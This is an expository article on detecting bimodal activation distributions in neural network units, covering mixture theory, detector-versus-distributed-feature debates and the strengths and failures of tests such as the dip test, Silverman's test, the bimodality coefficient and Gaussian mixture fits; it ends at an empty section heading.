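# Bimodal activation distributions in neural network units: how to detect them and what their prevalence means

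## What a unit's activation distribution is and why two peaks might matter

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons or nodes, and each unit takes a value for each input. A unit's activation distribution is the distribution of that value over all the inputs in a dataset. It often has one peak. When it has two, a natural guess is that the unit sorts inputs into two groups, such as images with a dog and images without. If most units worked like that, the network might be largely a collection of detectors, and a person could hope to understand it by working out what each unit detects.

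The number of peaks is an unreliable guide to whether a unit detects a class. Two peaks can arise without a class causing them, and a unit can respond strongly to one class while its activations still form a single peak.

### From weighted sum to histogram

A unit first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where training sets the weights w and the offset b. This sum is the pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed activation function to z, and the result is its activation. Three such functions come up repeatedly:

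- ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces every negative value by zero.
- The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1.
- GELU, zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced GELU as a smoother variant of ReLU. Unlike ReLU, GELU can be slightly negative, with a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, groups ReLU, GELU and SiLU (a similar function, common in language models) into one family. Each function multiplies z by the probability that z exceeds a threshold. The threshold is fixed at zero for ReLU, and follows a normal distribution for GELU and a logistic distribution for SiLU.

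To collect activation distributions, one freezes the trained network, runs it over a dataset and records each unit's activation on every input. This gives a matrix with a row for every input and a column for every unit, and the histogram of a column is that unit's activation distribution. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) do this for language models on their training samples, and keep each sample's label so that they can later split a column by concept. One can plot the histogram without labels, but needs them to tell what kinds of input make up each peak.

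A unit's activation distribution depends on which activations are included. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a unit is one channel, which has a value at every position in the image. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) pool the values from all positions in all images when they set a threshold for visualising a unit, but use only the highest value in each image when they use the unit as a classifier. The two methods give different distributions for the same channel, and these may have different numbers of peaks.

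Hendrycks and Gimpel write that the inputs to neurons tend to follow a normal distribution, especially with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a common mean and spread. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) accepts this for untrained networks with random weights but argues that it conflicts with how units behave after training. If units respond strongly only to particular features or classes, their values should look closer to a two-valued distribution than to a normal one. The paper reports activations as far as 140 standard deviations out in the last layers of an image classifier. Such extreme values rule out a normal distribution there, but they are evidence of a long tail rather than a second peak.

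### When two groups make two peaks

A mode is a local maximum of a density, and a distribution is bimodal if its density has two modes with a dip between them. A mixture is a distribution formed by pooling two or more component distributions. Being a mixture of two groups is different from being bimodal, though people often treat them as the same thing.

An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ has two peaks if and only if their means are more than 2σ apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, trace this result to 1904 and give a short proof. A Gaussian density bends downward within σ of its mean and upward beyond that. By symmetry, the mixture's density is level at the midpoint between the two means. If the means are more than 2σ apart, the midpoint is more than σ from each of them, so both curves bend upward there and the midpoint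 is the bottom of a dip. If the means are closer, both curves bend downward there and the midpoint is a peak. It is the only peak, because any other would have a mirror image and two Gaussians cannot make three peaks. At exactly 2σ there is still one peak. The dip is hardly visible when the gap is just over 2σ, and the midpoint is 36% lower than the peaks when the gap is about 3σ.

Unequal groups need a wider gap. Let the smaller group have share p, and write the gap as 2dσ. Setting the derivative of the mixture to zero shows that a second peak exists exactly when d > 1 and

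ln((1 − p)/p) < 2 ln(d − √(d² − 1)) + 2d√(d² − 1).

The table gives the required gap between the two groups' means. Its last column gives the balanced accuracy of a threshold halfway between the means at that gap. Balanced accuracy is the share of inputs sorted correctly in each group, averaged over the two groups.

| Share of inputs in the smaller group | Gap needed for a second peak | Balanced accuracy at that gap |
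| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 2.0σ | 84% |
| 3 in 10 | 2.7σ | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3σ | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.1σ | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7σ | 99% |

So a rare group can be almost perfectly separable and still leave no peak of its own, only a thicker tail.

The combined distribution of men's and women's heights has only one peak, although it is a textbook example of bimodality. In the US survey data that Schilling and colleagues use, the mean heights of young men and women differ by 5.2 inches, and the difference would have to be about 6.1 inches to produce two peaks. They also reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, which shows two humps even though all the students are men. Humps like these can appear by chance, which is why researchers use formal methods such as the dip test and mixture fitting.

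Inferring groups from peaks is somewhat safer than the reverse, as long as the groups are Gaussian. *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026) cites a theorem that a one-dimensional mixture of k Gaussians has at most k peaks, so two peaks imply at least two components. There can be more components than peaks, and *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) gives an example with five Gaussians and three peaks. If the components can have any shape, a single one can have several peaks.

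### Detector or general-purpose feature

A class detector is a unit whose high activation picks out the examples of one labelled class with few misses and few false alarms. Bau and colleagues found a candidate, unit 150, in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with no object labels. The unit responds to airplanes. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 object classes, including two airplane classes. A single threshold on the unit's peak activation separated those two classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

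If both groups were Gaussian with equal spread, this unit's 85.6% accuracy would correspond to a gap of about 2.1σ, barely enough for two peaks in a half-and-half sample. But airplanes make up only about one ImageNet image in 500, and at that share, according to the table, a second peak needs a gap of about 4.5σ. The unit's histogram over the whole dataset could easily have a single peak, with the airplanes in its upper tail. Most images above the threshold would then not show airplanes, so the unit would be a rather loose detector by the strict definition.

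The rival view is that most units are general-purpose features, which respond to many classes and help identify a class only in combination with other units. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) tested this by training classifiers on only the best few filters for each class. A few filters were enough for "person" and "bicycle", but most classes needed substantially more, which points to a distributed code. More recently, Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, edited the background texture of images and found a recognisable trace of the edit in each of several separate blocks of channels. In one vision network, weakening a fixed group of units increased the edit's effect on one class decision and reduced it on another, so the group had no single role. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers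 of CNNs* (2020) suggests that researchers may disagree because they study different networks or tasks, or use selectivity measures that are not comparable.

Someone who believes units are concept detectors will label them, watch the "weapon" unit for trouble, or delete it to remove the concept. If the unit is a general-purpose feature, the label misleads and the deletion damages other functions. Haider and colleagues used three standard methods to choose the units for a concept in language models, and with each method, masking those units also degraded the model on other concepts.

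Counting bimodal units does not directly test either reading. Showing that a unit is bimodal does not establish any of three separate claims: that the network would work as well if the unit's activation were reduced to one bit, that the unit detects a class, or that the network depends on the unit.

### Four units and ten classes

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, and that within each class a unit's pre-activation is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Four imaginary units differ only in their class means.

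| Unit | Class means | Shape of the pre-activation histogram | Picks out one class? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | one class at 6σ, nine at 0 | two heaps, 10% and 90% | yes |
| B | five classes at 6σ, five at 0 | two equal heaps | no |
| C | 0, σ, 2σ, …, 9σ | one broad heap | no |
| D | all ten at 0 | one heap | no |

Unit A is the kind of example people have in mind when they hope that two peaks indicate a detector. With a threshold at 3σ, its activation is above the threshold for 99.9% of inputs in its class and 0.1% of other inputs.

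A unit can detect a class without having a bimodal activation distribution. If A's favoured class were at 3σ instead of 6σ, the second peak would disappear, because a class that makes up a tenth of the inputs needs a separation of 3.3σ to form its own peak. The unit would still detect the class fairly well. A threshold at 2.2σ would catch 79% of the class, and 86% of the inputs above the threshold would belong to it.

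Unit B shows that two peaks are not sufficient either. Its peaks are as clean as A's and the dip between them is deeper, but a high value only narrows the class down to five candidates. B still supplies more information about the class than A does, one bit against about 0.47, and four units like B with suitably different groupings could together identify all ten classes. General-purpose features like B, with two-peaked histograms, may be common. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, concluded that hidden units in a small network for handwritten digits behave like binary classifiers that divide inputs into two nearly equal categories. Each category must then include more than one of the ten digits.

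Unit C has a different mean for every class, and the lowest and highest means are 9σ apart. But neighbouring classes overlap so much that the histogram has a single, flat-topped peak. The histogram's shape therefore doesn't show how much the unit's value depends on class.

Real units can have this layered structure. Haider and colleagues split the activations of single neurons by concept and found that each concept had a roughly Gaussian distribution with its own mean. They describe the overlap between these distributions as limited for the most responsive neurons and heavy for the least responsive, so some of these neurons may have several peaks and others one. Their check that each concept's distribution is close to normal is lenient. It allows the cumulative distribution to differ from a normal one by up to 0.1. An equal mixture of two Gaussians 3σ apart differs by only about 0.06, despite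 a 36% dip between its peaks, so a concept that itself consisted of two groups could pass.

Unit D carries no information about class. ReLU sets half of its values to exactly zero, so its histogram becomes a spike at zero with a tail to the right. This is not bimodal, since the tail only falls, but any rule that sorts values into zero and non-zero will find two groups of equal size. If D's mean were raised to σ, 16% of the values would sit in the spike and the rest would form a hump around σ, with a dip in between. ReLU would then have turned a single Gaussian peak into two peaks. Spikes at zero are common. In the face-recognition network of *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014), about half of a typical neuron's activations are at or near zero.

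The other activation functions distort the shape too. A sigmoid turns a Gaussian pre-activation centred on zero into a distribution with two peaks whenever the pre-activation's standard deviation exceeds √2, because it compresses extreme values towards 0 and 1. GELU concentrates values just above its minimum of −0.17. It is therefore usually better to look for two groups in the pre-activations.

Zero is not a natural dividing line for smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identifies units whose English activations are separated from those of other languages at negative values. Counting positive activations misses these units. The method divides the languages into two groups for every unit, but the paper states that this is a way to select units and does not assume two peaks.

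### Two heaps within a unit, two heaps across units

The distributions discussed so far each come from one column of the matrix, which holds a single unit's activations over many inputs. They are easy to confuse with the distribution of a per-unit statistic across a layer. For example, one can compute each unit's firing rate (the share of inputs for which its activation is above zero) or class selectivity, and check whether those values have two peaks across the layer. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli* (2016) makes a related distinction between a column of the matrix and a row, which holds the responses of all units to one image.

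Claims that units fall into two kinds are common, but they concern differences between units rather than the distribution of activations within one unit. In neuroscience, *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) divided cells in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, into two populations by the share of stimuli each cell responds to. A follow-up, *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015), replaced the two populations with one continuous, skewed distribution, using two parameters instead of three. In artificial networks, *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) describes hidden units that separate during training into those with weights concentrated on a few inputs and those with weights that alternate in sign over a wide range. This split is in the weights, so it does not establish what any unit's activation histogram looks like.

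Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared units that recur in independently trained models with units that do not. In larger models the recurring units were more selective on average, while the others stayed unselective. The researchers had defined the two groups beforehand, and a widening gap between their averages need not produce two peaks even in the distribution of selectivity across units, let alone in a single unit's activations. Men's and women's heights likewise differ on average without necessarily forming two peaks when combined.

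Either kind of bimodality can also occur without the other. In a layer of only B-like units, every unit is bimodal, but all of them have the same selectivity, so the distribution of selectivity across the layer has one peak. A layer that mixes units like C with units like D splits into units that depend on class and units that do not, although no unit's pre-activation histogram has two peaks.

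## Statistical tests and mixture models for a single unit

Judging a histogram by eye is unreliable because its humps depend on the bin width and on chance. Several formal methods exist, but they often disagree about the same data. The dip test, the excess-mass test and Silverman's test assess the number of peaks in the density. The bimodality coefficient is a quick score based on skewness and kurtosis. Gaussian mixture models fit components to the data, and two components can produce a single peak, as the height data showed.

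All of these methods treat the values as independent draws from one distribution. This is reasonable when each input supplies one value per unit, but not when a researcher pools the values from every position of a convolutional channel. Neighbouring positions in an image tend to have similar values, so the sample holds less information than its size suggests and the p-values are too small.

### The dip test

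Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced the most widely used test in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It has four steps.

1. Draw the empirical distribution function Fₙ(x), which is the share of the n values that are at or below x. It is a staircase from 0 to 1, steep where values are dense and flat where they are sparse. It needs no bin width.
2. Find the unimodal distribution function closest to the staircase. A density with one peak rises and then falls, so its distribution function steepens up to the peak and levels off afterwards. It has a single S shape, convex and then concave. Two peaks make two S shapes, one above the other.
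3. Measure the largest vertical gap between the staircase and this closest S-shaped curve. The gap is the dip, D = min over G of maxₓ |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|, where G ranges over all unimodal distribution functions.
4. Compare D with the dips of many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. The p-value is the share of those samples whose dip is at least as large as D.

Step 2 builds the closest unimodal function from two kinds of curve, so it doesn't have to search through infinitely many candidates. *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (Chasani and Likas, 2020) describes both. The greatest convex minorant is the highest convex curve that never rises above the staircase, like a string pulled tight beneath it. The least concave majorant is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the staircase. The closest unimodal function follows a greatest convex minorant on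 the left and a least concave majorant on the right, with a straight piece in between. *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* (Bauer, Leiber and colleagues, 2023) gives the running time as O(n) on sorted data. Sorting takes slightly longer, O(n log n), so the test is fast even for thousands of units.

The dip of a sample of n values lies between 1/(2n) and 1/4. The sample 0, 0, 1, 1 reaches the maximum. Its empirical distribution function jumps to 1/2 at 0 and to 1 at 1. A unimodal distribution function can jump only at its mode, so it cannot match both jumps. The closest fit is a straight line from 0 at x = −0.5 to 1 at x = 1.5, which differs from the empirical function by 1/4 on both sides of each jump.

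Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* applies the dip test to the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. Of 10,000 uniform samples of the same size, 0.21% had a dip at least as large as the geyser data's, so p is about 0.002. In practice, software looks up the p-value in a table of simulated dips. Bauer and colleagues replace the table with a smooth formula that works for any sample size. The p-value is the probability of a dip at least as large as the observed one if the data came from a uniform distribution. Bauer and colleagues describe it as the probability that the sample is unimodal, which is a common mistake.

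The dip test uses the uniform distribution as its reference because, in large samples, no other unimodal distribution produces larger dips. The uniform density is flat, so random clumps easily look like separate peaks. This choice makes false alarms rare but the test very conservative. For a uniform distribution, the dip shrinks like 1/√n as the sample grows. It usually shrinks faster for a distribution with a distinct peak, so the threshold is far too high for most unimodal distributions. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, simulated ten unimodal distributions. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the dip test rejected unimodality in fewer than 0.2% of samples of 1,000 values. Bauer and colleagues got a p-value of 0.99 for each of two Gaussian samples, one of 500 values and one of 20,000. A well-calibrated test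 would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for unimodal samples.

A significant dip is therefore strong evidence of more than one peak, but a non-significant dip is only weak evidence of a single peak. *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the manual for the test's R package, includes an example with two groups of 50 values whose means are three standard deviations apart. The underlying density falls by 36% between its two peaks, yet most such samples do not give a significant result.

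### Excess mass, and why the dip test misses rare groups

The excess-mass test looks different but turns out to use the same statistic when the question is one peak or more. Draw a horizontal line at height λ across the density. For any interval, take the probability inside it and subtract λ times its length. The largest value that a single interval can reach is E₁(λ), and the largest total for two separate intervals is E₂(λ). The test statistic is the largest difference between them over all heights:

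Δ = max over λ of [E₂(λ) − E₁(λ)].

If the density has two peaks, a single interval must either leave out the smaller peak or include the valley, where the density is below the line. Δ is large when both options lose a lot of excess mass. If the density has one peak, a second interval adds nothing and Δ is zero, apart from sampling noise. Δ is exactly twice the dip, according to the documentation of the R package *Multimode* (2018). The original version of the test also computes its p-value from uniform samples, so it is conservative, like the dip test. It assumes a continuous density. Unlike the original dip test, it can be extended to test two peaks against three or more, by comparing three intervals with two.

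The link between the two statistics explains why the dip test can miss units that detect a rare class. A second interval around a small group can add at most the group's share p of the inputs, so Δ cannot exceed roughly p, and the dip cannot exceed roughly p/2, however far the group is from the rest. For example, Bau and colleagues describe an airplane unit. Airplanes make up one in 500 ImageNet images, so even a perfect airplane detector would have a dip of at most about 0.001. With 50,000 images, the formula of Bauer and colleagues puts the 5% threshold at about 0.0024. The dip test would need some 300,000 images to flag such a unit.

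The same calculation for the hypothetical units of the previous section gives a dip of about 0.093 for B, whose two modes contain equal numbers of inputs, and about 0.015 for A, whose favoured class makes up a tenth of the inputs. B would pass the 5% threshold with around 30 inputs, while A would need around 1,400. The dip therefore depends on how evenly the inputs divide between the modes as well as how far apart the modes are, so the test more easily detects units like B, which do not pick out any one class.

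ReLU causes a different problem, because it can add a peak that wasn't in the unit's input. If unit D's mean is raised to σ, ReLU turns its single-peaked distribution into a spike at zero and a hump. The resulting dip is about 0.014, almost the same as for unit A. Strictly, this isn't a false alarm, since the activations do have two peaks.

Many equal values also violate the assumption of a continuous density. *Multimode* perturbs repeated values slightly before computing the excess mass. Greene, Finak and Gottardo (2018), in *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections*, replace them with random values spread over the space up to their neighbours, which splits one large step in the empirical distribution function into many small ones. Both methods still leave a very narrow peak at zero. Running the test on pre-activations avoids this problem.

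Rejecting unimodality shows only that there are at least two peaks. Greene and colleagues extend the dip test to check for exactly two. They split the sorted values at every possible point, compute the dip on each side, and multiply each dip by its side's share of the values. They keep the split where the larger of the two weighted dips is smallest. If that larger weighted dip is small, two peaks are enough. They tabulated reference values only up to 400 inputs, because trying every split is slow.

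### Silverman's critical bandwidth

Silverman's test starts from a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram made by replacing each value with a small Gaussian bump and averaging the bumps. The standard deviation of each bump is the bandwidth, h. As h increases, the curve changes from a ragged line with many peaks to one broad hump. Different standard rules for choosing h can give different numbers of peaks. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues show this with the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, a classic test case because the printers used a mixture of papers. One common rule gives a curve with at most four peaks, and another gives more than seven.

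Silverman proposed measuring how much smoothing it takes to leave a single peak. The critical bandwidth h₁ is the smallest h at which the estimate has only one peak. With Gaussian bumps, the number of peaks never increases as h grows, so a computer can find h₁ by repeatedly halving an interval. In a large sample, two equal Gaussian heaps with standard deviation σ and means g apart merge at h₁ = √(g²/4 − σ²). This follows from the 2σ rule, because smoothing raises each heap's variance to σ² + h². For unit B, where g = 6σ, h₁ is about 2.8σ. For a single Gaussian heap, h₁ shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

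The p-value comes from a bootstrap, which draws artificial samples from the smoothed curve at h₁, where smoothing has just reduced the curve to a single peak. The test rescales each sample to have the same variance as the data, then computes its critical bandwidth. The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose critical bandwidth is at least as large as the observed one.

Silverman (1981), in *On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates*, proved that as the sample grows, the critical bandwidth tends to zero if the density has one peak and stays above a positive constant if it has more. The proof assumes that the density is smooth, is confined to a bounded interval, and has no flat shoulder, meaning a point where slope and curvature are both zero. Silverman expected that a condition on the tails could replace the bounded interval, but did not prove it.

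Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues explain that on an unbounded range the critical bandwidth generally depends on the most extreme values and not on the peaks. An isolated value forms its own small bump until h is a sizeable fraction of its distance from the rest. This is a serious concern for network units. The image classifier in *Filtered Batch Normalization* had activations up to 140 standard deviations from the mean, so for such a unit h₁ could mostly reflect the outliers. Hall and York (2001) count peaks only inside a chosen interval. They also multiply the critical bandwidth by a factor that corrects the p-value, since the plain bootstrap does not converge to the right one even in very large samples.

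Silverman's uncorrected test is usually too cautious. The curve at h₁ has a flat shoulder where the second peak has just disappeared. Artificial samples drawn from it easily form a second peak there, so their critical bandwidths are larger than those of samples from an ordinary single-peaked distribution. In simulations by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, the test almost never rejected unimodality for single-peaked distributions, even at a nominal rate of 10%. When used to test two peaks against more, it instead rejected far too often for a distribution with some outliers. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) nevertheless reports that Silverman's test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples.

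Two test cases in *critband* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a paper on a Python package for this kind of analysis, give an idea of the power of Silverman's test. Each case has 600 values from two equal Gaussians with means 2.5 standard deviations apart and a 13% dip between the peaks. The test gave p = 0.25 for one and p = 0.055 for the other. This difference is sampling noise, because the two cases are the same distribution up to shift and scale, although the paper lists them as different. Both results are misses, since the true density has two peaks, but Zhang and Wang call them correct non-rejections.

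Zhang and Wang's results also show that simply counting peaks can be unreliable. For 500 values in two unequal groups, an R function reported 772 peaks at its default bandwidth. Rounding errors in the nearly empty space between the groups are a likelier cause than too little smoothing, which Zhang and Wang blame, because an average of 500 equally wide Gaussian bumps cannot have more than 500 peaks.

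Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues propose a test that combines the two approaches. It uses the excess-mass statistic but computes the p-value from samples drawn from a slightly modified critical-bandwidth curve instead of the uniform distribution. The modification removes flat shoulders and matches the sharpness of the peak to that of the data. False-alarm rates are close to the nominal level for most of the ten single-peaked distributions. For one of them, the test rejected 5.2% of 1,000-value samples at the 5% level. Its power relative to the Hall–York test varies. In one distribution with a small second peak, the Hall–York test detected the second peak and the excess-mass tests did not. In several others, with 50 values, the Hall–York test was the weakest.

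The bootstrap makes these tests slower than the dip test. Zhang and Wang timed R's version at 0.8 to 1.6 seconds per case, with at most 600 values and 199 artificial samples. At that speed, a layer of 4,000 units would take about one to two hours.

### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient needs no search or simulation. For a large sample it is

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

The bimodality coefficient is the squared skewness plus 1, divided by the kurtosis. Skewness measures asymmetry and is zero for a symmetric distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, in standard deviations, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. By convention, a coefficient above 5/9 (about 0.556), the value for a uniform distribution, indicates bimodality. The coefficient comes from the manual of the statistics software SAS. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz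 and colleagues, 2013) gives the version for small samples, which replaces the denominator with the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) plus 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)). Confusing kurtosis with excess kurtosis is a common programming error.

When a unit's values form two groups of equal size, they lie on both sides of the mean with few near it and no long tails, so kurtosis is low and the bimodality coefficient is high. Kurtosis rises as the groups become unequal. At a split of about 21% to 79% it equals 3, the same as for a Gaussian, however far apart the groups are. *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery* leaves kurtosis out of its method for this reason. The coefficient's skewness term corrects for the rise in kurtosis, because unequal groups also make a distribution lopsided. If each group shrinks to a single point, the coefficient is exactly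 1 for any split.

But a single heap can be lopsided too. The exponential distribution has its peak at zero and only falls from there. Its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis 9, so

BC = (2² + 1)/9 = 5/9,

exactly the threshold. The exponential belongs to the gamma family, in which a distribution with shape k has skewness 2/√k and kurtosis 3 + 6/k. Inserting these gives

BC = (4/k + 1)/(3 + 6/k) = (k + 4)/(3k + 6).

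For k = 0.5 this is 4.5/7.5 = 0.6, above the threshold of 5/9, even though the density again only decreases. The value exceeds the threshold for every gamma distribution with k below 1, but none of these distributions has two peaks.

| Distribution | Peaks | Bimodality coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | one | 0.33 |
| Two equal Gaussians 3σ apart | two | 0.49 |
| Unit C (ten evenly spaced classes) | one, flat-topped | 0.49 |
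| Uniform | none, flat | 0.56 |
| Exponential | one, at zero | 0.56 |
| Gamma with shape 0.5 | one, at zero | 0.60 |
| Unit D after ReLU | one, at zero | 0.68 |
| Unit A (one class in ten at 6σ) | two | 0.70 |
| Unit B (five classes in ten at 6σ) | two | 0.72 |

Unit D is the most worrying case for neural networks because its pre-activation is Gaussian noise, yet after ReLU it scores 0.68, nearly as high as the clean detector A. A researcher who relied on this coefficient to survey ReLU activations could report bimodal units throughout a layer that contained none.

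The coefficient also misses real peaks. Two equal Gaussians must be 3.7σ apart to exceed 5/9, although a second peak appears at 2σ.

Experiments with other data are consistent with this arithmetic. Pfister and colleagues built a skewed sample with one peak that had a higher coefficient than a similar sample with two. In *Quantifying Polarization*, Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 values from a steadily falling distribution, and the coefficient indicated strong bimodality. The coefficient also has no known sampling distribution, and hence no p-value. Pfister and colleagues suggest computing both the coefficient and the dip test and trusting the result when they agree. For skewed activations, nearly all the evidence from such agreement would come from the dip test.

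### One Gaussian or two

The remaining approach is to model the values as a mixture of two Gaussians, with density

f(x) = πN(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + (1 − π)N(x; μ₂, σ₂²),

where N is the Gaussian density and π is the share of the first component. The usual fitting method is expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from a guess at the five parameters and alternates two steps:

- For each value xᵢ, compute the probability rᵢ that it came from the first component: rᵢ = πN(xᵢ; μ₁, σ₁²)/f(xᵢ).
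- Update the parameters. The new π is the average of the rᵢ, and the new μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the values weighted by rᵢ. The second component uses the weights 1 − rᵢ.

Each round either raises the likelihood, which is the probability density of the data under the model, or leaves it unchanged. The result can be a local optimum, so researchers commonly try several starting points. Fitting a single Gaussian only requires computing the mean and variance, without iteration.

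EM can break down when a component shrinks onto a single value, because its variance then tends to zero and the likelihood to infinity. Hellwig, Hengstler and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*, encountered this problem with single outliers and switched to components with equal variances. The exact zeros of a ReLU unit have the same effect, so a two-Gaussian fit to its activations can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood just by centering one component on the zeros.

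Two Gaussians always fit at least as well as one, so a fair comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L,

where m is the number of parameters, n the number of values and L the maximised likelihood. Lower is better. One Gaussian has two parameters and two Gaussians have five, so the mixture wins if it raises ln L by more than 1.5 ln n. For 10,000 inputs that is 13.8 in total, or 0.0014 per input.

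This threshold is so low that almost any departure from a Gaussian shape can pass it. For example, the exponential distribution with mean 1 has only one peak, but a single Gaussian fits it poorly because it is symmetric and puts a sixth of its probability below zero. Two Gaussians fit better, one for the values below 1.7 (weight 82%, mean 0.62, standard deviation 0.46) and one for those above (weight 18%, mean 2.7, standard deviation 1). This pair raises the average log-likelihood by at least 0.16 per value, and EM's optimum is at least as good. The total gain grows in proportion to n while the penalty grows only with ln n, so a few dozen values are enough for BIC to prefer two Gaussians, even though the second one describes the distribution's tail and not a second peak.

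Much milder skew has the same effect in larger samples. A gamma distribution with shape 100 has skewness 0.2 and looks almost perfectly Gaussian. Fitting two Gaussians instead of one improves the average log-likelihood by about 0.003 per value. With 10,000 inputs, BIC favours two Gaussians by around 40 points, and researchers commonly treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence. Two Gaussians do describe the data better than one, but this isn't evidence of two groups or two peaks.

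Keith Ashman, Christina Bird and Stephen Zepf's 1994 paper *Detecting Bimodality in Astronomical Datasets* says that two components are powerful evidence of two populations if theory gives strong reasons to expect a single population to be Gaussian. Otherwise, the paper recommends looking for a similar split in a second variable. Theory rarely gives such reasons for trained units, but class labels can supply the second variable.

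Ashman's D, from the same paper, measures how far apart the two fitted components are:

D = √2 |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The customary requirement is D > 2. When the two groups have the same standard deviation σ, D is the distance between their means in units of σ, and a half-and-half mixture has two peaks exactly when D > 2. The requirement is too lenient when the groups differ greatly in size. For example, a group with 1% of the inputs at a distance of 4σ has D = 4 but no peak of its own. The requirement can also be too strict, because a narrow group that overlaps a wide one can form a separate peak with D below 2. This happens when the wide group has standard deviation σ and the narrow group contains a fifth of the values, with standard deviation 0.2σ and a mean 1.2σ away, which gives D = 1.7.

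BIC and D both wrongly indicate that unit C is bimodal. Its distribution is unimodal with a flat top, which two Gaussians fit better than one. With more than about 200 inputs, the two-Gaussian model has the better BIC, and its D is about 2.6. The fitted mixture also has two peaks, so plotting it would not reveal the error. Comparing it with the raw histogram might, and the dip test would, because C's true dip is essentially zero.

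A related score, the bimodality index, also accounts for the sizes of the two groups. It multiplies the gap between their means, in standard deviations, by √(π(1 − π)), where π is the fraction of activations in one group. The recommended cutoff is 1.1. Equal groups reach it at a gap of 2.2σ and a 10% group at 3.7σ, both close to the point where a second peak appears. A 1% group would need a gap of 11σ, although it forms a peak at 4.1σ.

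### How far the methods disagree

Hellwig and colleagues applied seven scores for bimodality to the activity of 22,283 genes (strictly, gene probes) in tumours from 194 breast cancer patients. This closely resembles a survey of a network's units, with genes in place of units and patients in place of inputs. The share of genes counted as bimodal depended on the method. The dip test rejected unimodality for 8 genes (0.04%), while 1,596 (7%) exceeded the cutoff of the bimodality index.

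The dip test and the likelihood comparison of one and two Gaussians make opposite errors. ESR1 and erbB2 are well-established cases of bimodality in breast cancer. The bimodality index ranked them 50th and 338th, but the dip test ranked them 9,055th and 15,987th because the groups are unequal in size. The top-ranked genes in the likelihood comparison had one main cluster and scattered outliers.

Using two methods together helps only if they fail on different data. *KitBase Expanded*, a study of mutations in rice, combines a bimodality coefficient above 0.555 with a BIC difference above 10. Both criteria are sensitive to skew, so a skewed distribution with a single peak can pass both. The study takes logarithms first, which reduces the risk for its data but is not possible for activations that include zeros or negative values. For a unit, it is better to combine the dip test with a Gaussian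 mixture, preferably on pre-activations. The dip test helps avoid mistaking a skewed or flat-topped peak for two peaks, and the mixture gives the size of the smaller group, which shows whether the dip test could have detected it.

| Method | Question | Typical false positive | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dip test | Is the distribution further from unimodal than a uniform sample would be? | Rare; a spike at zero made by ReLU is a real peak but not a second group | A rare group, or a shallow dip in a small sample |
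| Excess mass with bootstrap | Do two intervals capture much more probability than one? | Some irregular single heaps in small samples | A small second peak |
| Silverman's test | Does it take unusually heavy smoothing to leave one peak? | Usually rare; outliers can distort the result | A shallow dip between overlapping groups |
| Bimodality coefficient | Is (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis above the uniform's value? | A skewed single heap, including most ReLU activations | Equal groups less than 3.7σ apart |
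| One or two Gaussians, by BIC | Do two Gaussians describe the data better than one, after a penalty? | Any non-Gaussian single heap in a large sample | Overlapping groups in a small sample |
| Ashman's D | How far apart are the two fitted components? | A flat-topped heap, or a rare group without its own peak | A narrow heap on the shoulder of a wide one |

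## Splitting a unit's activations into two clusters

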